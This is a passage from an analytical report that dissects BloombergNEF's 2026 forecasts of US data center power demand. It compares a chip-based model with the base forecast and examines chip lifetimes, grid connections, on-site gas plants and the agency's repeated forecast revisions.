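| 8 years | 151 GW | 188 GW |
| 11 years or more | 207 GW | 207 GW |

If shipments grow and chips last five years, subtracting retired chips lowers the total by 55 GW. That would account for most of the 63 GW gap between BNEF's two models in 2033, so it matters whether BNEF has already subtracted retired chips.

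BNEF doesn't say directly whether its model accounts for chips being retired. It describes the 325 GW as capacity "added", which could mean either total shipments or the net increase. It also lists replacing chips "more rapidly" among the things that could close the gap between its models. That wording implies that the model already includes some rate of replacement, although BNEF could also have written this about a model in which chips never retire.

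The 64% share is slightly more informative. Tom's Hardware and ITdaily both apply it to the chips in place in 2033, yet it equals the ratio of the amounts added over the whole period. This suggests that BNEF treats the 325 GW as capacity that would be running in 2033, either because it has subtracted retirements or because it assumes there won't be any.

The model's growth over time favors the first explanation. BNEF puts the gap between the models at 42 GW in 2030, according to Utility Dive. Adding that to the base forecast of 118 GW gives 160 GW for the chip-based model in 2030, which leaves 47 GW for the next three years, or about 16 GW a year. Even if the US already had 20 GW of these AI servers at the end of 2025, it would need to add 28 GW a year from 2026 through 2030 to reach 160 GW. A fall of more than 40% in net annual additions would be odd if chip sales kept rising, unless older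 servers were being retired. Servers installed in 2026 would start to reach the end of a five-year life in 2031.

The slowdown is much smaller if BNEF's gaps compare capacity added since 2023 instead of total capacity. In that case, if the base forecast grows steadily between 2030 and 2035, the chip-based model would reach about 140 GW in 2030, and annual additions would fall only from 24 GW to 22 GW. Slower sales growth or more efficient chips could easily explain that drop. The 325 GW is more likely than not to be net of retirements, but the evidence is thin.

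If the 325 GW figure is net of retired servers, manufacturers would have to ship about 440 GW of servers to have 325 GW running in 2033, assuming a five-year life and 25% annual growth. At the B200's power needs, that is more than 170 million chips.

### Why 64% for the US?

BNEF has published the US share but not how it arrived at that figure. Each percentage point adds 3.25 GW to the US total, so a 50% share would reduce the total to about 163 GW even if world chip sales stayed the same. BNEF lists a larger share of chips going abroad as one way the gap could close.

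In July 2025 the consultancy London Economics International used the same kind of comparison to argue that US forecasts were too high. Its report, written for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, found that projected US data center load in 2030 would require 90% of the world's chip supply. The report called this "unrealistic", according to Utility Dive. BNEF's numbers give the opposite result. If its base forecast for 2033 is 63 GW below the chip-based figure, US data centers would need at most 44% of the chips in the model, even if they all ran AI.

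The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in their target year and in the US forecasts they tested. Expectations for chip production have also risen a great deal. For example, TechInsights now expects annual sales to pass $500 billion in 2028, a year earlier than it previously forecast. A larger supply makes a given amount of US construction look more feasible, but it also means that a 64% share amounts to more gigawatts.

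Export rules could raise or lower the US share. TechInsights noted in January that US restrictions on chip sales to China were still under discussion. Tighter limits would leave more American-designed chips for buyers elsewhere, including in the US, while looser limits would send more to China. It is also unclear whether the Bloomberg Intelligence outlook includes chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei. If it doesn't, the US share of all the world's AI computing would be lower than 64%.

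### How much electricity would the chips use?

Press coverage of the July forecast also cites 1,935 TWh of electricity use worldwide, a figure that seems to come from this model, but outlets disagree about what it measures. ITdaily describes it as additional demand by 2033 if the current pace of AI development continues. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *До 2035 року дата-центри у США споживатимуть в 4 рази більше електроенергії* (2026) also gives it as growth, while TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) presents it as the total for all data centers. Both articles credit TechCrunch.

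The arithmetic supports the first reading. Running constantly, 325 GW would use 2,847 TWh a year, so 1,935 TWh implies 68% utilization. City AM gives BNEF's 2025 world figures as 84 GW and 500 TWh, which also works out to 68%. Scaling 500 TWh from 84 GW to 325 GW gives 1,935 TWh, to the nearest TWh. Someone at BNEF or TechCrunch probably assumed that the new AI servers would have the same utilization as the average data center in 2025.

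BNEF's ordinary world forecast is a less decisive test. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), from November, has demand almost quadrupling to 2,354 TWh by 2035, an increase of roughly 1,750 to 1,850 TWh depending on the starting year. An increase of 1,935 TWh by 2033 would be larger and come two years earlier, as one would expect from an upper bound. But a total of 1,935 TWh in 2033 would also fit the forecast quite well, so TechSpot's version isn't absurd. However, the exact match with the 325 GW would then have to be a coincidence, which seems less likely.

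The 68% may be too low for AI servers, which tend to be busier. At 80%, the same 325 GW would use nearly 2,300 TWh. The calculation also makes sense only if all 325 GW is still running in 2033, which further suggests that BNEF's total covers working servers rather than everything shipped.

At 68% utilization, 207 GW in the US would use about 1,230 TWh a year, equal to 29% of the country's total electricity consumption in 2025. At 80% utilization, it would use 1,450 TWh, or 35%. These figures exclude data centers that do ordinary computing.

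### Is 207 GW really an upper bound?

The 207 GW figure for US capacity is an upper bound only if chip sales don't exceed Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast. BNEF removed the limits on power and construction, but it still relies on that forecast, and forecasts of chip sales have been both too low and too high. TechInsights has had to raise its forecast, and SemiAnalysis has just cut its own.

It is also unclear whether a sales forecast can be free of other constraints. Companies that can't find power for their chips will eventually order fewer of them. If Bloomberg Intelligence took this into account, its forecast already reflects some of the limits on power, and the unconstrained figure should be higher. If it assumed that buyers would always find power, the forecast may include many chips that nobody will order. BNEF's list of ways to close the gap includes customers buying fewer chips than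 it modeled.

Timing adds a smaller uncertainty. A chip uses no power until it is installed in a server in a finished building. At the average pace of 30 GW a year, a six-month delay between sale and installation would leave 15 GW of the world total uninstalled at the end of 2033. The amount would be larger if shipments were still growing, because shipments in the final year would then be above average.

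Because the model multiplies its terms, a 10% error in any one of them changes the US result by about 21 GW. If the number of running chips, the power per chip, the allowance for other equipment and the US share were all off by 10% in the same direction, the correct figure would be around 136 GW (if all four were too high) or 303 GW (if all four were too low). Errors in unrelated terms would usually partly cancel, so a total error of about 20%, or 41 GW, is more typical. But these terms are somewhat related. For instance, a power shortage in the US could lower chip sales and push more of the remaining chips abroad.

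## Why do the two models differ, and by how much?

BNEF's chip-based model projects 42 GW more demand than its base forecast in 2030 and 63 GW more in 2033. The 2030 figure comes from a briefing the day after publication, where BNEF's analysts said 42 GW is more than four times New York City's peak load, according to Utility Dive. The 2033 figure is in BNEF's public summary. At the base forecast's pace of about 15 GW a year, 63 GW would take roughly four years to build.

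The 63 GW difference is hard to reconcile with BNEF's other published numbers. Subtracting it from 207 GW leaves 144 GW for the base forecast in 2033. But BNEF expects 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Interpolating between those figures gives 159 GW in 2033 if capacity grows by the same percentage each year, or 164 GW if it grows by the same amount. These estimates are 15 to 20 GW higher than the 144 GW implied by the subtraction.

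### Additions or totals?

BNEF is most likely comparing added capacity rather than total capacity. It describes the 207 GW as capacity added between 2023 and 2033, so the matching figure from the base forecast would also exclude capacity already running at the start. BNEF's slides in EESI's *Understanding Load Growth and Energy Affordability* (2026), from a briefing for US policymakers, put data center power demand at 23 GW in 2022, 28 GW in 2023 and 34 GW in 2024. Adding the 2022 figure of 23 GW to 144 GW gives 167 GW in 2033, only slightly above the smooth path.

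The two readings imply very different construction rates after 2030.

| If the 144 GW is... | Total in 2033 | Growth per year, 2031–2033 | Growth per year, 2034–2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total capacity | 144 GW | 9 GW | 25 GW |
| Capacity added since the start of 2023 | 167 GW | 16 GW | 14 GW |

If 144 GW were total capacity rather than additions, construction would have to slow to less than its 2025 pace right after 2030 and then almost triple. Some bunching late in the period is plausible, since a typical project started in 2026 by a developer outside the big four would not open until 2034 or 2035, but a swing that large is not plausible. BNEF's wording also fits additions better, because it compares what chip shipments imply "should get built" with what BNEF forecasts will be built.

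This is still an inference, because a timing mismatch could also produce the 63 GW gap. The base forecast passes 144 GW around the end of 2032, so BNEF would get that gap if it compared chips sold through 2033 with buildings opened by the end of 2032. Nothing it has published suggests that it did.

If BNEF does compare additions, the gap grows in gigawatts but not as a percentage. Additions by 2030 would total 95 GW in the base forecast and 137 GW in the chip-based model. By 2033 they would total 144 GW and 207 GW. By either year, developers would have built about 70% of the capacity that chip sales imply.

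If the 207 GW figure counts only additions, it would leave out the 23 GW that was running before 2023 and every data center built since then for ordinary computing. The usual description of the chip-based result would then be misleading. Utility Dive reports that there could be "207 GW of U.S. data center demand by 2033", and a reader who compares that with the other model's 194 GW in 2035 could easily conclude that the models nearly agree and differ mainly by a couple of years.

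The two models' figures are also comparable only if they measure power at the same point in the building. BloombergNEF's *2026 Sustainable Energy in America Factbook* (2026) defines power demand in its US series as the electricity used by the entire facility, and lists IT capacity separately. Its estimate for 2025 was 41 GW. BNEF's July report put the actual figure at just over 47 GW, 16% above forecast, which implies the same forecast of about 41 GW. The base forecast therefore almost certainly includes cooling and other overhead. The chip-based figure probably does too. If it covered only IT equipment, converting it to facility power at a PUE of 1.3 would widen the gap from 63 GW to 125 GW.

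### Why the real shortfall is larger

BNEF writes in its summary that the real shortfall is more than 63 GW because the chip-based model counts only AI servers. Subtracting the base forecast from the chip-based estimate treats every data center, including those that store photos and process payments, as available for AI chips.

A like-for-like comparison uses only the AI part of the base forecast, which is about half of the 167 GW total, according to BNEF's public figures. That is about 84 GW, so the chip-based model's forecast is about 123 GW higher.

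That is probably too high, because colocation sites can hold AI servers too. BNEF's December forecast, which put non-AI demand at about 64 GW in 2035, allows a rough correction. If BNEF's view of ordinary computing hasn't changed, AI would account for the other 130 GW of the new 194 GW total, or 67%. Applying that share to 167 GW gives 112 GW, which reduces the gap to 95 GW.

The like-for-like gap is probably between 95 and 123 GW, and closer to 95. It could be larger because AI's share is likely to be lower in 2033 than in 2035 if it is still rising, and because a little of the AI capacity in the base forecast was running before 2023. The gap could be smaller if the 64 GW in the December forecast included colocation sites full of AI servers.

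With the same numbers, the chip-based model would give a US total of 262 to 290 GW, made up of 207 GW of AI servers and 55 to 84 GW of ordinary data centers. BNEF has not published such a total, but it fits the phrase "data center demand" better than 207 GW does.

### Four ways to close the gap

BloombergNEF lists four developments that could close the gap between the two models: operators replace chips sooner, more chips go abroad, customers buy fewer chips, or developers build faster than they ever have. It doesn't say how large any of these changes would have to be, so the table gives estimates for each one on its own, both for BNEF's 63 GW gap and for a like-for-like gap of 95 GW.

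| Change | Starting value | To remove 63 GW | To remove 95 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster replacement | 5-year chip life (assumed) | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| More chips abroad | 64% of chips in the US | 44% | 34% |
| Fewer chips bought | 325 GW worldwide | 226 GW | 176 GW |
| Faster building | 15 GW a year, 2026–2033 | 23 GW a year | 27 GW a year |

**Faster replacement.** The table is based on two assumptions: shipments grow 25% a year, and BNEF's model already subtracts chips retired after five years. Operators would then have to replace chips after 2.8 years to remove 63 GW. If BNEF's model instead never subtracted retired chips, replacing them after 4.5 years would be enough.

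Estimates of how long chips last vary by more than a factor of two. Hyperscalers write their chips off over five or six years, but the hardware loses its economic value in about three, according to an analysis reported by Fortune (2026). National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry puts the replacement cycle at two to three years, while Nvidia says its customers use a cycle of four to six. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

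Evidence on how long chips are actually used is just as mixed. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running language models on second-hand chips, says many data center chips are due to be phased out about every three years. But *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, use chips intensively for five to six years and then move them to lighter work for several more. A public research center has less reason than a cloud company to buy the newest hardware, so Jean Zay's chip lifetimes are probably near the long end of the range.

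A life of 2.8 years is therefore possible, but only if nearly all operators replace their chips as early as the pessimists expect. A chip that will never earn back its purchase price can still be worth running if it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. When power is scarce, however, an operator whose building is full can add new chips only by removing old ones, so the shortage would encourage faster replacement. Some of the removed chips would go to second-hand buyers, who also need power, so only chips that are scrapped or exported would free up capacity in the US.

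For more chips abroad to account for the difference, the US share would have to fall from 64% to 44%. The US share of future shipments would have to fall somewhat further, because chips already installed in the US are unlikely to move. Current construction shows little sign of this shift. By Arnold's count, the US had 69% of the capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025.

Other countries would also have to build much faster than they do now. BNEF's chip-based model puts 118 GW of AI servers there over eleven years, and the extra 63 GW would bring that to 181 GW, or about 16 GW a year. These countries had 7.2 GW of IT capacity under construction in September 2025. If overhead adds 30% and construction takes 2.4 years, the US average, that is only about 4 GW a year for data centers of every kind. The count may miss some sites, especially in China, but probably not enough to explain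 a fourfold difference.

BloombergNEF's November report on grid policy finds that grid constraints are delaying projects in Europe as well as in the US, and that Spain ranks connection applications by sustainability criteria. Singapore requires data centers to serve national strategic goals. Some emerging markets can connect data centers relatively quickly, and they are the more promising destination for chips because sending them to places that are also short of grid capacity would mostly move the shortage.

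Selling 30% fewer gigawatts of chips worldwide would close the 63 GW gap. Customers have already bought some of those chips, so future sales would have to fall by more than 30%. The required drop would be 34% if 20 GW of the US figure was running at the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis made a revision of that size in November, when it cut its power forecast. Sales forecasts differ by even more, with TechInsights' figure for 2030 almost three times Omdia's. Omdia (2025) expected growth to slow because customers were moving to smaller, specialized models and each generation of models was becoming more efficient. TechIntelPro (2025) reports that the same forecast had growth peaking in 2026. The market has since far outgrown Omdia's numbers, but efficiency gains could still reduce demand later in the period.

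This looks like the easiest of the four to imagine, partly because a shortage of space would discourage chip orders. The two models would then agree even if no one built more data centers.

**Faster building.** US capacity grew from 23 GW at the end of 2022 to 47 GW at the end of 2025, so developers have already added 24 GW of the 144 GW in the base forecast. They would add the other 120 GW over the next eight years, at 15 GW a year. To add 207 GW instead, they would need to build 23 GW a year through 2033, nearly twice the roughly 12 GW they added in 2025. If the extra capacity couldn't start opening until 2029, they would need to add about 28 GW a year from then on.

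Long development times make this harder. To open by the end of 2033 at average development speeds, a hyperscaler's project must start by about September 2028, and another developer's must have started by about August 2025. The extra capacity would have to come from hyperscalers, from projects already underway, or from developers who build much faster than average.

The 63 GW gap would shrink to about 4 GW if customers bought 10% fewer chips, the US share fell to 58%, operators replaced chips after 4.5 years instead of five, and developers built 10% faster. These changes are all small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which is a good reason not to treat 63 GW as a firm prediction of a shortage. The same changes would leave about 40 GW of the like-for-like gap.

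### Is energy really the cause?

BNEF attributes the 63 GW gap to "energy constraints", and there is good evidence that energy matters a lot. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) describes a report in which the research firm Gartner identifies access to power, rather than chips, as the possible limit on AI by 2030. In a Deloitte survey of power companies and data center operators, 72% called power and grid capacity very or extremely challenging, a larger share than for any other problem.

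But 65% of the companies in the same survey were worried about supply chains and 64% about security, so power was not far ahead. The categories also overlap. Tom's Hardware reports waits of up to five years for high-power transformers, which could count as an energy constraint or a supply chain problem.

BNEF's own analysts have given broader explanations. In April 2025, Kou and Limandibhratha attributed their relatively conservative forecast to the difficulty of securing land, power and permits and then managing construction. Mark Daly's doubts about the build rates, which he described to Latitude Media, also concerned much more than energy. At the July briefing, BNEF's analysts said the uncertainty between the two models came from the growing size of projects, the availability of power and how efficient developers become at building.

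The base forecast can't separate these causes, because it seems to account for energy limits mainly through past build rates. A project that failed for lack of a tenant lowers those rates just as much as one that failed for lack of a grid connection.

Part of the gap may come from projects that nobody has announced yet. If BNEF counted only projects it knew about in July 2026, it would miss about 2.2 years of hyperscaler projects that could still open by the end of 2033. The base forecast adds just under 4 GW of hyperscaler capacity a year, so BNEF would leave out about 8 GW. Other developers add about 11 GW a year. If they all built as fast as the hyperscalers, the total left out would rise to 32 GW, or about half of the 63 GW gap, but most of them are much slower, so that figure is too high. The effect would be smaller still if BNEF included an allowance for unannounced projects, which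 it may have done.

A lack of proposals is probably not the main problem. BloombergNEF's Factbook counted 236 GW of US IT capacity in early 2025, including early-stage announcements, and the pipeline has grown by more than 100 GW since. In the chip-based model, the chips require only 183 GW of new US capacity from 2026 through 2033. But BNEF expects many of the proposed projects to fail or open too late.

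Energy is probably the largest reason for those failures and delays, because securing power is a major part of the preconstruction stage, which takes most of the time. BNEF's phrase is still an overstatement, because even with unlimited electricity there would be a shortage of electricians and local opposition, and some of the 63 GW may represent chips that nobody will buy.

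## Could the grid and on-site gas plants power either outcome?

Energy may be the main reason developers will build less than chip sales imply, so it matters how much power they could get. According to Latitude Media, BNEF expects most data centers to have a grid connection, but it also expects many on-site gas plants.

### What does connecting to the grid involve?

A developer first asks the local utility for the amount of power it wants at a site. Planners then study, often for years, what upgrades the grid would need, such as new transmission lines or larger transformers, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants in US* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. They must check that the network could serve the site on the days of highest demand, even if a major line or transformer failed. Once the developer and the utility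 agree on who pays, the utility gets permits, orders equipment and builds the upgrades. The site then starts drawing power, often in stages. The whole process can take up to a decade.

Existing lines rarely have enough spare capacity for a gigawatt campus, so it usually needs upgrades, and the largest transformers alone can take five years to arrive. Planners studying one project also have to assume which others will go ahead. When a large applicant drops out, they may have to redo the studies for everyone behind it, so speculative requests slow down serious ones. Power plants also face long waits for grid connections, as Inside Climate News points out, so a region can finish the lines to a data center and still lack the generation to supply it.

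Waiting for power is expensive because it delays the return on the chips, which are worth far more than the power supply, according to Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026). At 2.56 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt can power about 390,000 B200s, worth $13.7 billion at an assumed $35,000 each. If the chips last five years, each idle month wastes about $230 million of that value.

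A gas plant on the developer's own site avoids most of the wait. Developers can get permits for these "behind the meter" plants, which sit on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and build them without approval from utilities or grid operators, according to Fortune (2026). As recently as around the start of 2025, virtually all developers planned to take all their power from the grid, wrote Michael Thomas, founder of the market intelligence firm Cleanview, quoted in Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026).

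### How does BNEF arrive at 48 GW of on-site gas?

BloombergNEF estimates that the most data center demand the US grid has ever connected in one year is 10 GW. If the grid never does better, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the base forecast. The published figures roughly reproduce this:

- Data centers had 47 GW of capacity at the end of 2025.
- Ten years at 10 GW a year adds 100 GW, for a total of 147 GW.
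- The base forecast for 2035 is 194 GW, which leaves 47 GW.

Rounding easily explains the missing gigawatt. (A record of 9.9 GW would be enough.)

Each extra gigawatt the grid connects per year reduces the need for on-site gas by 10 GW. The base forecast would need no new on-site gas if the grid connected 14.7 GW a year, but 67 GW if it connected 8 GW a year. BNEF's assumption is optimistic in that the grid would have to match its best year ten times in a row. But past connection rates may understate how much the grid can connect, since utilities can't connect data centers that developers haven't finished, and developers have never tried to open 15 GW a year.

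The same calculation for 2030 gives 97 GW on the grid and leaves 21 GW for on-site gas plants. Nearly half of the on-site gas capacity would therefore have to be running by the halfway point.

BNEF's 48 GW is the capacity that would still lack a grid connection in 2035, about a quarter of the total. Many developers plan to use their gas plants only until they get a grid connection. A campus that opens on gas in 2028 and joins the grid in 2032 uses part of the grid's 10 GW that year, and its plant no longer counts toward the 48 GW. If many plants are temporary in this way, developers would have to build more than 48 GW of them by 2035, though they could move some turbines from one site to the next.

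### Why do press accounts give 7.1 GW and a 19 GW shortfall?

Tom's Hardware cites the same BNEF research but gives different numbers. It puts the single-year record at 7.1 GW. At that pace, the US would be 19 GW short of the base forecast in 2035, even after counting on-site gas.

Those two numbers are consistent. At 7.1 GW a year, the grid would supply 118 GW by 2035, leaving 76 GW unmet. On-site gas would have to cover 57 GW of that to reduce the shortfall to 19 GW. BNEF has target opening dates for about 69 GW of announced gas plants, and it could have reached 57 GW by subtracting 18% for spare turbines, cancellations or plants due after 2035.

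They are harder to reconcile with a record of 10 GW. The two records may measure different things. The smaller is 71% of the larger, which could be the ratio of IT capacity to whole-facility capacity at a PUE of 1.4, or of average draw to installed capacity at a utilization of about 70%. But then the 19 GW shortfall should convert at the same rate, to 27 GW of installed capacity. On-site gas would be supplying only about 21 GW of the 48 GW, so BNEF would have had to ignore most of the plants with target dates. BNEF may also have revised its estimate between the client report and the public summary. Public information isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

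The 10 GW figure fits BNEF's other data better. US capacity grew by about 12 GW in 2025, and BNEF found only 2 GW of on-site gas operating at data centers worldwide in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). That leaves around 10 GW for the grid. If the grid had connected no more than 7.1 GW, almost 5 GW would have had to open that year without a grid connection.

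Meeting the base forecast would take 48 GW of on-site gas at BNEF's published connection rate, and about 76 GW at the rate reported in the press. The first figure looks more likely to be right, but the second is a reasonable stress test.

### How much gas would the chip-based model need?

BNEF hasn't published the equivalent figure for the chip-based model. If the grid connects 10 GW a year for eight years, the same method gives 127 GW of grid-connected capacity in 2033. The need for gas then depends on what the 207 GW covers.

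| What the 207 GW covers | US total in 2033 | From the grid | Left for on-site gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All US data centers | 207 GW | 127 GW | 80 GW |
| All capacity added since the start of 2023 | 230 GW | 127 GW | 103 GW |
| AI servers only, with ordinary data centers extra | 262–290 GW | 127 GW | 135–163 GW |

The 230 GW total is the base forecast for 2033, about 167 GW, plus BNEF's 63 GW gap. This total most closely matches how BNEF seems to compare its models, but the bottom row is closer to what the country would need if all the chips arrived. Under the base forecast, data centers would need only 40 GW of on-site gas in 2033. If the grid connected 7.1 GW a year, all of these gas figures would be 23 GW higher.

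BloombergNEF doesn't think developers have announced enough credible on-site gas to meet the demand in the chip-based model, unless the grid gets significantly better at connecting data centers. Developers have announced 124 GW of on-site gas, but BNEF regards 50 GW of it as speculative. The remaining 74 GW is less than the smallest requirement in the table. BNEF adds that the speculative projects provide "some extra head room", and all 124 GW would cover the 103 GW in the middle row. But developers would have to finish more than 80% of the announced capacity within eight years.

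With 74 GW of on-site gas power, the grid would have to connect almost 14 GW a year from 2026 through 2033 for data centers to reach 230 GW. Reaching 262 to 290 GW would require 18 to 21 GW a year, about twice the record.

### How solid are the gas plans?

BloombergNEF has matched about 69 GW of the 124 GW, or 56%, to a target opening date. The other 55 GW has no date, and BloombergNEF calls 50 GW of it speculative. To supply 48 GW by 2035, developers would have to complete 39% of all announced capacity, or 69% of the capacity with dates.

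Thomas says, in an article that Human Progress quotes, that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached commercial operation. At that rate, the 124 GW would yield 37 GW, 11 GW less than the base forecast requires. The grid could make up the difference by connecting about 11 GW a year instead of 10 GW, so the base forecast could still be met under this fairly pessimistic assumption.

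The historic success rate of gas proposals may not apply well to on-site plants, though. Most earlier projects had to find customers and wait for a grid connection, and a plant beside a data center can skip both. If the data center is canceled, the plant usually is too, but then nobody needs the power. The base forecast already leaves out many campuses that BNEF expects to fail, so the important question is whether the successful ones get their turbines. The overall success rate is only a loose guide to that.

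BNEF's count of proposed gas-fired capacity alongside data centers rose from 114 GW worldwide in March to 181 GW by November, including 165 GW in the US, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). At a 30% success rate, 165 GW would yield about 50 GW, just enough for the base forecast. The nonprofit Global Energy Monitor had 189 GW of US on-site gas in its pipeline by mid-2026, while Newsroom America gives a little over 115 GW as of October. With so much disagreement about what to count, a jump of 40 GW in four months is weak evidence of how many plants will be running in 2035. Announcing a plant costs very little, and Fortune notes that the rush has produced some "phantom projects".

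Construction is a better test. In March, BNEF found about 7.5 GW of on-site gas under construction. By November, according to Newsroom America, Cleanview counted 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating. The firms may use different definitions, but the increase is large enough that some of it is probably real. Up to 2 GW of the operating capacity was already running at BNEF's 47 GW starting point, so about 19 GW counts toward the 21 GW that the base forecast needs by 2030. Developers would have to start and finish another 29 GW to meet the base forecast for 2035, or at least another 61 GW to meet the chip-based model's forecast for 2033.

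Turbines could be the bottleneck. Rhodium Group reports that they are on back order, and most of the projects BNEF tracks have no disclosed equipment supplier, according to Latitude Media. Some developers may have signed contracts without announcing them, but the rest will have to wait behind utilities that also want turbines.

Performance problems at Stargate Abilene and Colossus 1 suggest to BNEF that "some capacity may take longer to reach full output". Latitude Media reports that developers have completed only one fully off-grid data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which runs on gas turbines and batteries. It opened in record time partly because it used dozens of highly polluting generators without permits, which other developers can't count on doing. Tim Hade of Voltus, an energy company, argued on a podcast that powering a data center this way is harder than forecasts assume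 because too few people can do the electrical work.

An off-grid site also needs spare turbines because it can't draw power from the grid when a turbine breaks down. If developers install 1.2 GW of turbines for each gigawatt of data center (a reasonable assumption), 48 GW of data centers needs 58 GW of plants. That is 83% of the capacity with target dates, compared with 69% without spares.

### Where will power be tightest?

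Power in one region mostly can't serve a data center in another, although national totals are calculated as if it could. PJM, the grid that includes northern Virginia, had about 16 GW of data centers at the end of 2025, and ERCOT in Texas had 8.9 GW, together just over half of the national total, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). By 2035, data centers would use 34% of PJM's electricity and 22% of ERCOT's.

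PJM has a problem with generation as well as power lines. In December 2025, BNEF expected the region to have 31 GW of data centers by 2030, while the EIA expected 28.7 GW of new generation there, according to the American Public Power Association. That comparison made the problem look worse than it was, because it counted both existing and new data centers but only new power plants. But BNEF has since raised its national forecast for 2030 by 52%. If PJM's figure rose in proportion, the region would have 47 GW of data centers in 2030, 31 GW more than in 2025. That growth alone would exceed the new generation, even if no old plants closed and no other customers used more power.

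PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive in July that the grid's managers don't fully grasp how much data centers have changed their situation, according to Inside Climate News. His office has attributed a 75.5% increase in the region's power costs to data center demand, Tom's Hardware reports.

Texas has more planned on-site gas than any other state, so developers in ERCOT are better placed to operate without the grid for a while. Grid connections there may get slower. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT to audit data center projects for public subsidies, water use and effects on local communities before connecting them, according to S&P Global.

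Generation could fall short nationally too. Bank of America estimates that the US might need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over the next five years and that regulated utilities are likely to add only about 93 GW of it, Utility Dive reports. Independent companies, which build many of the country's power plants, especially in PJM and Texas, should build some of the other 137 GW. S&P Global expects about 80 GW of new gas capacity through 2030. BNEF's sum leaves all this out and assumes that a data center with a grid connection will be able to draw electricity from it.

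### Could policy speed up grid connections?

BNEF reviewed 17 markets in its November 2026 report on grid policy, which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned. It found that most policies to speed up connections are too new for anyone to judge how long data centers take to connect under them. Some of these policies aim to remove weak applications from the queue, and others aim to process serious ones faster.

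Financial commitments have the best evidence. Applicants pay fees or deposits, or agree to a minimum bill whether or not they use the power. Ohio Power's tariff works this way, and it cut the utility's queue from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. But a shorter queue doesn't necessarily mean faster connections. Planners can presumably finish studying 13 GW sooner, and they can avoid designing upgrades for campuses that will never be built, but they still have to wait for transformers.

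Many grid operators also require applicants to show that a project has reached a certain stage. These rules are easy to write and place little burden on credible developers, but BloombergNEF found minimal evidence that strict ones lead to faster connections. Texas has begun studying large requests in groups instead of one at a time, which should reduce rework when an applicant drops out. BloombergNEF has not yet seen evidence that the state's first round, called Batch Zero, has helped.

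Utilities don't always have much reason to shrink their queues. A regulated utility earns a return on what it invests, so a long list of customers helps it justify building more. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, says this profit model complicates efforts to curb speculation, as do public opposition and changing state policies.

"Bring your own generation" rules let a data center connect to the grid sooner if its developer adds new power plants to offset its demand. BNEF thinks these rules can speed up access. They also address the shortage of generation, which a shorter queue doesn't. In much of the US, however, developers can comply by building new gas plants, which require the same scarce turbines as other gas projects. Ireland's rules are also likely to encourage gas, but they require developers to match 80% of their annual demand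 with additional renewable energy.

A data center can also accept a "non-firm" connection, which lets the utility cut its supply when the grid is under strain. The utility can then connect it before finishing every upgrade, because many upgrades are needed for only a few hours a year. BloombergNEF finds that this can speed up connections. The arrangement would suit campuses that already have gas plants, since they could run their own turbines when the utility cuts their supply and use the grid the rest of the time. If many of them did this, utilities could connect more than 10 GW a year without building much more, and fewer campuses would depend entirely on their own gas in 2035.

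## Why do the analysts say forecasting has become harder?

Forecasters now have to predict grid policy, among many other things. "BNEF underestimated installed data-center capacity in 2025," its analysts write in the July client report, which Utility Dive quotes. They say forecasting has become harder because new projects are flooding in, many of them are enormous, power may not be available, and nobody knows how much more efficient developers will get at building.

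### How much has BNEF changed its forecast?

BNEF raised its forecast for 2035 twice in 15 months. The last column of the table shows how much capacity developers would have to add in an average year to meet each forecast.

| Forecast | Latest capacity at the time | Capacity in 2035 | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 35 GW (2024) | 78 GW | 3.9 GW |
| December 2025 | 40 GW (2025) | 106 GW | 6.6 GW |
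| July 2026 | 47 GW (end of 2025) | 194 GW | 14.7 GW |

The April forecast was deliberately cautious about how quickly developers could get land, power and permits. The December increase came mainly from early-stage projects, which were also getting bigger. Of the nearly 150 projects that BloombergNEF had added to its tracker over the previous year, nearly a quarter were larger than 500 MW, more than double the share a year earlier. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) reports that developers announced more than 140 projects within "the past few months", which makes the surge look more sudden than BloombergNEF's wording does.

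In July, BNEF said the biggest reason for its increase was the 101 GW of growth in the pipeline, and it also cited shorter development times. Tom's Hardware points out that the jump reflects planned projects rather than construction.

The revisions also moved the expected growth much earlier. In April 2025, BNEF expected the US to reach 78 GW in 2035. In December, it expected about the same capacity by 2030. If capacity grows steadily along the path of the July forecast, the US will reach 78 GW in early 2028.

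Some of the increase in BNEF's July forecast may come from a better count of what developers had already built. In December, BNEF thought US capacity had grown by about 6 GW in 2025, and its forecast required 6.6 GW a year. By July it had found that capacity had grown by about 12 GW that year, and the new forecast requires 14.7 GW a year. Repeating 2025's actual growth for ten years would give 167 GW in 2035, or 61 GW more than the December forecast. That difference equals about 70% of the July increase and doesn't include any new announcements.

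BNEF doesn't describe its method this way, so the match may be partly a coincidence. The 12 GW could also include some older buildings that BNEF missed in 2024, which would make the real pace slower. Still, a 6 GW error about one year's construction grows to 60 GW if a forecaster assumes the same pace for a decade.

An unbiased forecaster would raise a forecast twice in a row about a quarter of the time, so two increases in a row don't prove that BNEF's forecasts are biased downward. But after a change of 83% in seven months, another large revision in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

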